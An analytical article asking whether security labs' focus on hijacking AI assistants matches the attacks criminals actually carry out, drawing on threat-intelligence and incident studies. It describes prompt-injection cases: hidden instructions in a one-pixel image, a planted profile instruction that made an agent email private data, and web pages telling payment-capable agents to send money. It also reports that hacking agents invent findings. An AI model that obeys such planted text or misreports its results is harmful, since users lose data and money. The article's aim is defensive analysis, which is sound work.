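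In another experiment, the researcher told the model to choose a published memory flaw in a programming-language interpreter and prove that an attacker could exploit it. After a few hours and about two minutes of his prompting, the model could control which instruction the processor would run next. It later opened a command shell, but didn't achieve the full attack he wanted under the restrictions he had set. He thought he could have done better himself, but that it would have taken him about a week.

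AI saved less time on writing reports. The maintainer who receives a report didn't choose to use AI and may be busy, so the researcher must check every claim before sending the report. He often found it faster to write the report himself.

For a hosted assistant, the balance between the stages would probably change. A crash in an interpreter is easy to confirm, and the agent can retry on its own computer as often as it needs. Proving an attack on the email assistant takes repeated runs on someone else's service, which may limit how many messages a customer can send. But models are good at rewriting text, so they can produce hundreds of versions of a malicious email for the researcher to test.

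Directing AI is also a skill, according to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges and studied 41 of the 95 competitors, mostly undergraduates. The competitors had an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. Over time, many stopped asking it for help with small steps and handed it whole challenges. Vague prompts and missing context often limited them more than the model's reasoning did.

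Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to AI agents working alone, in 12 combinations of agent software and model. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 to run. Competitors with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience also did well. The groups were small, though, and the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had solved with AI, which partly reflects hacking practice. Unlike contestants, who know each challenge has an answer, researchers testing a real product don't know whether there is a flaw to find.

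Companies that build hacking agents also report results outside contests. In CTech's *An attack against closed commercial software used to take a government*, Alex Mor, research manager at A Security, says one researcher using commercially available models took a day to find a serious flaw in Zoom. The flaw let anyone in a meeting take over another participant's computer, and Zoom fixed it before A Security published. Ziv says his agent found the first two of five sandbox escapes in an attack on a large company's cloud. Outsiders can't check that claim yet because the flaw is still going through coordinated disclosure.

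Mor told CTech that agents invent findings, lose track of earlier information and pursue wrong ideas for too long. They also tend to report a flaw and stop, when a good human tester would ask what else the flaw makes possible. His researchers therefore spend much of their time writing down judgments they once made by instinct, such as how much evidence is enough and when to doubt a result.

Checking AI's work has become a larger part of security jobs generally. In an ISC2 (2026) survey of 856 professionals who use AI in their work, 63% said they had spent more time reviewing its output over the past year, and some 89% had seen an AI recommendation lead to a wrong outcome at their organisation. While 26% thought AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, 62% disagreed.

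Those skills may be harder to acquire if AI does the routine work. Snyk's researcher built his career on complex flaws that he could find only because he knew a particular codebase very well. He warns that someone who lets a model read the code will learn less about it, and so may be less able to find the difficult flaws the model misses.

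## Does the new focus match what attackers do?

Most of the flaws that researchers report in AI assistants have not been used in any known attack. The labs may have moved too far ahead of attackers, or they may be doing their job, since vulnerability research exists to find flaws before attackers use them. Knowing what attackers break into now helps to judge which is true, and Google publishes some of the largest counts.

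### What attackers exploit

Google's threat analysts count the zero-days that attackers exploit each year. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) reported 90 for 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Technology made for businesses accounted for 43 of them (48%), the most Google has recorded in any year, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. The other 47 were in products for individual users, mostly operating systems. The count has no category for AI products, so any exploited zero-days in them would probably be among the 22 business flaws outside security and networking.

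Zero-day counts are a poor measure of ransomware activity, though. Charrier and colleagues attributed only nine of the 90 zero-days to groups that were probably after money, and only two of those nine reportedly led to ransomware. Extortionists often have easier ways in. The attacker who used Hive entered through flaws that Microsoft had already patched, and ShinyHunters exploited Salesforce sites that customers had misconfigured.

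When extortionists do use a zero-day, they may choose software that holds many business records. In 2025 a group calling itself Cl0p exploited flaws in Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their operations. The attacks had begun by 9 August, weeks before a patch was available. In late September the group emailed executives at many organisations and claimed to have stolen their data.

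THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) rounds up research released around Black Hat in August. Phishing, stolen credentials, misconfigured systems and software supply chain weaknesses remained the central risks. In one set of findings, 75% of completed investigations involved problems with identity or privilege. Security companies produced much of this research, and a company that sells identity protection benefits from that figure, just as an AI security company benefits from worries about agents.

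A second Google study, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), looks at AI software directly. It compares the flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 with those that attackers were known to have exploited. It counts 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

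The analysts found 2,076 flaws in AI-related software over the whole period, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that 782 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were in agent orchestration frameworks, a group that includes Langflow, and 212 were in serving software. Google could confirm attacks on only a handful of the flaws and had not seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. Help Net Security names three exploited flaws, one in LiteLLM and two in Langflow, all of which are conventional software flaws.

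Research on AI software seems to be about as far ahead of attackers as research on other software. Attackers exploited a handful of the 1,500 AI flaws, and at the general rate of one in 431 they would have exploited three or four. These numbers are too small for a finer comparison. Attackers more clearly favour security appliances and other devices at the edge of a company's network, which accounted for about 20 of the flaws exploited in 2026, or 14%.

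Automated research further widens the gap between the flaws researchers find and the flaws attackers exploit. THE Journal reports that NOVA, a research system built by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, confirmed 14,090 flaws in open-source projects in two months. That is about 100 times as many as Google saw attackers exploit in eight months.

Google's study is less informative about hosted assistants such as Copilot, because their flaws often don't get a CVE. The rough match between research and exploitation applies mainly to AI infrastructure.

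### What investigators find inside companies

Mandiant, Google's incident-response and consulting business, sees the AI systems that companies have built. Its *AI risk and resilience* (2026) concludes that novel attacks specific to AI, such as model theft, are rarely the most pressing problems. More often, the problem is that employees use AI tools the security team doesn't know about, or that standard scanners overlook the software around a model. Assistants also make old permission mistakes worse, because an employee can now find a badly protected file by asking for it.

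One company's application used an outside provider's model, so the company had no model or training data of its own to protect. Its leaders still worried about model theft and training data poisoning, and told the security team to prevent both. Mandiant instead found that the developers had stored customers' chatbot conversations in the browser history, where anyone with access to the computer might read or alter them.

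That story counts against alarming research about exotic attacks, but not against all research on AI products. Mandiant's own testers have hijacked customers' assistants. In one test, they hid instructions in a one-pixel image, and the model followed them even though a person couldn't see them. In another, a permission flaw let them plant a lasting instruction in a user's profile, and the agent then emailed them private data every time that user logged in. Mandiant sells such tests and recommends them in the same report, so it has an interest in both findings. Still, it tested systems that companies had built for their own use, which makes its results more realistic than an attack on a researcher's trial account.

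Google's view of the threat changed during 2026. *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* describes Google's February report, in which the company said it had not seen advanced government-backed groups directly attack leading models or generative AI products. It had, however, seen companies and researchers make many attempts to copy its Gemini model by questioning it.

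By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) called AI a "high-value target for attacks". Its main example was the criminal group TeamPCP, which compromised AI software and the components it depends on. Attackers then tried to use that access to reach victims' wider networks and deploy ransomware or demand money, much as the Hive user had used Exchange to get in. The attacks on LiteLLM and Langflow fit the same pattern, so research on AI infrastructure matches observed attacks much better than research on hijacking assistants does.

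### Attackers who use AI

Some of the most widely quoted evidence about AI and crime is about the tools attackers use and provides little information about what they attack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who all work for Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done with Claude and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

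Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, and nearly 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network).

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the possible damage. Claude graded the skill. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned, and are even less likely to hold for attackers who use other models.

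None of these figures measures attacks on AI products. Some of the account holders must have talked Claude into helping them, which is a kind of attack on a model, but Claude wasn't their intended target. The study sorts activity by technique, not by the product attacked, so writing a program to steal browser passwords could fall into the same category as writing one to steal keys from an AI gateway.

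The highest-scoring attacker shows how easily people could confuse attacks that use AI with attacks on AI products. Anthropic calls this actor GTG-1002 and says it broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools through MCP and let the agent choose many of the steps. The agent got into one victim's cloud through a conventional flaw in a web server, then collected keys and moved on. The agent, coding assistant and MCP servers were all the attacker's own tools, so a product that protects a company's email assistant from prompt injection would not have stopped the attack.

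Later cases look similar. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which an attacker had left exposed on a server. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it without waiting for a person. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts said the mechanics of such intrusions "remain the same" because attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but that agents make the intrusions faster and larger. Defenders need to patch quickly to stop this kind of attack, so the case supports the older research on SaaS and ransomware more than the newer research on AI products.

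### Prompt injection by real attackers

In a study published in April 2026, Google searched the public web for signs that attackers had started using indirect prompt injection. It used Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The researchers first searched for well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection, so they used Gemini to judge whether the text belonged on the page, and people checked the results.

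Much of what the researchers found was harmless or self-serving. Some site owners told assistants to change their tone, and others asked them to recommend the owner's business over its rivals. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A few pages tried to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the reader's files. Google thought the delete command it examined was unlikely to work, and its example of attempted data theft was a site owner's experiment.

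The researchers also found no significant use of the more advanced data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Attackers could have copied these prompts but mostly hadn't, at least on the public web.

Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gave no totals, so the number may still be small. Its scan of public pages in Common Crawl also misses unusually worded injections and most social media. Common Crawl contains no private email, shared documents or calendar invitations, where EchoLeak, GeminiJack and several of the browser attacks began, so the scan can't show whether attackers are using these channels.

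Forcepoint, a security company, found attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. Another had instructions meant to steer payments to a donation link. Several websites used the same injection templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. But neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

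Unit 42 reported a more elaborate attempt from December 2025. *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* describes a website that used 24 injection techniques at once to get past AI systems that review advertisements. The number of techniques suggests that the site's owner was serious, but hidden text on a page doesn't by itself prove that an AI system approved the advertisement.

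The password-hunting add-ons that Zenity found on the skills.sh registry came closer to the harm the labs warn about. They targeted agents that people really used, although Zenity's figures don't show how many users lost anything.

Researchers' demonstrations, such as GitLost, prove that attacks can work against deployed products, but not that criminals want to use them. The planted pages and add-ons show that some people do, without showing how often they succeed. A confirmed theft from a customer would be evidence of both intent and success. Microsoft reported no sign of one involving EchoLeak, and Varonis reported no sign of one involving CoSnitch.

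### Why research might need to come first

Vulnerability research is most useful when it finds flaws before attackers do. According to Unit 42's timeline, DEVCORE reported the Exchange flaws it found to Microsoft only after the first attacks, and customers would have been better off if it had found them a year earlier. Researchers would give up that advantage if they waited for a wave of agent hijacks before studying them.

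Waiting would also become riskier as companies let agents send email, run commands and make payments. Forcepoint's researchers say these abilities make agents high-impact targets. Google expects injection to become more attractive to attackers for the same reason. It thinks injection used to be unattractive because hijacked systems often couldn't carry out an attacker's orders reliably, but today's agents can.

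Makers also need time to secure their products. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". If protection depends on finding and closing attack routes one by one, a maker can't catch up quickly once attackers arrive.

Early publication can also help attackers. Google's analysts think most of the growth in exploitation in 2026 came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI tools make it easier to turn a patch or a published demonstration into a working attack. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week.

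That risk is much larger for software that customers must update themselves than for a hosted assistant whose provider has fixed the flaw for everyone. JadePuffer's attack on a Langflow server, for example, came more than a year after the patch. So publication is riskiest for AI infrastructure, where attackers are already active.

The lack of known hijacks may also reflect poor records, since a hijacked agent's requests can look normal. Mandiant found that many security teams didn't know where to start with AI systems and often didn't understand the basics of what to monitor. It advises them to ask developers for records of which tools an agent used and in what order, so they can notice when an agent opens a database and then immediately contacts an outside service. A company without such records could suffer a hijack and never learn the cause.

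This is a fair reason for caution, but no one can disprove it while the records are missing, and a lab could use it to justify any amount of research. It also applies better to spies, who have no reason to demand payment, than to extortionists. In the Oracle attacks, suspicious activity began as early as July 2025, and the criminals revealed the theft themselves in late September, when they emailed victims to demand payment. If extortion gangs were regularly stealing data through assistants, some victims would receive similar demands, and investigators could trace at least a few back to the assistant.

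### Money, ego and what the makers fixed

A security company can benefit when its lab demonstrates an attack, even if no attacker ever uses it. CTech writes that research teams are often the public face of a security company and that their reports bring it prestige in a crowded market. In CTech's *We are digital fighters*, Jonathan Elkabas, who studies identity systems at the security company Semperis, said some researchers' urge to broadcast their break-ins is "really about money and ego." He said people want to show that they are productive and to announce their success on LinkedIn.

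Ofir Hamam, head of offensive security at Terra Security, disagreed. He sees the community as humble and open, and thinks the people who boast tend to be less technical. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security called the work mentally heavy and said that a researcher's confidence can fall during a long spell without findings.

Researchers in such a spell can turn to AI products. Fewer people have tested a new assistant than have tested Windows, and a hijacked chatbot is easier to explain to a journalist or a conference audience than a memory error. PleaseFix had a memorable name and a Black Hat talk, and Zenity, the company behind it, sells protection for agents. A name helps customers look up a flaw in a hosted product that never received a CVE, but it also makes one research team's work sound like a new threat.

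Even publicity about genuine flaws takes up security teams' limited time. Mandiant warns that teams can spend that time on theoretical risks that don't apply to their own systems, as the company worried about model theft did. False claims are also increasing. Markovic reports that defenders now face a flood of AI-written exploits that "are claimed to work but don't".

Even if security labs publish these findings to promote themselves, the makers of the affected products have confirmed many of them. Google fixed GeminiJack, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and CoSnitch, and ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher. These companies had no reason to invent flaws in their own products, and Microsoft and Google compete with many of the labs in selling security.

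A fix shows that the flaw was real, but not that an attacker would have used it or that the same researchers would have done less good by studying stolen passwords. Publicity is more likely to influence what researchers study than whether their individual findings are true. The missing inventories and badly set permissions that Mandiant describes may do more damage than an invisible instruction in an email, but few conferences would give a talk about them a prominent slot.

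### What data would show a mismatch?

The existing figures don't count research and confirmed attacks in the same categories, as a fair comparison would. About a third of Varonis' posts in 2026 concern AI products, while only a handful of the 141 flaws that Google saw attackers exploit were in AI software. This apparently large mismatch is hard to interpret because the number of blog posts doesn't measure research effort, and one exploited flaw can affect a single company or thousands. The table shows what Google's study can and can't compare for January to August 2026. The total for all software is calculated from the study's rate of one in 431.

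| Target | Flaws disclosed | Flaws known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|
| All software | About 61,000 | 141 |
| AI-related software | More than 1,500 | A handful |
| Hosted assistants | Many never enter the CVE catalogue | A count of CVEs misses most of them |

To get better data, investigators would record for each incident how the intruder got in, which product the attack depended on and what the victim lost. They would separately mark whether the attacker used AI, exploited AI infrastructure or hijacked an agent. JadePuffer would fall into the first two categories but not the third. Labs would then classify their own projects the same way, preferably measuring each category by the hours researchers spent, because counting flaws would favor labs with the best automated scanners.

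The comparison should also allow for delay, because research published in 2026 might prevent attacks in 2027 or 2028. Comparing research and attacks from the same year would make all early work look misplaced. The comparison would need to account for how many companies use each product as well, since a rarely used agent will have few victims however insecure it is.

Incident responders could supply much of this evidence from their case files. For hosted assistants, the best evidence is in the logs of providers such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Providers have reason to play down attacks on their own products, and security research labs have reason to exaggerate them, so an outside body that could inspect both sets of records would be more convincing than either. If those records were good enough to catch agent hijacks and still showed almost none after several years, the labs would find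 it hard to justify so much work on hijacks by citing the threat.
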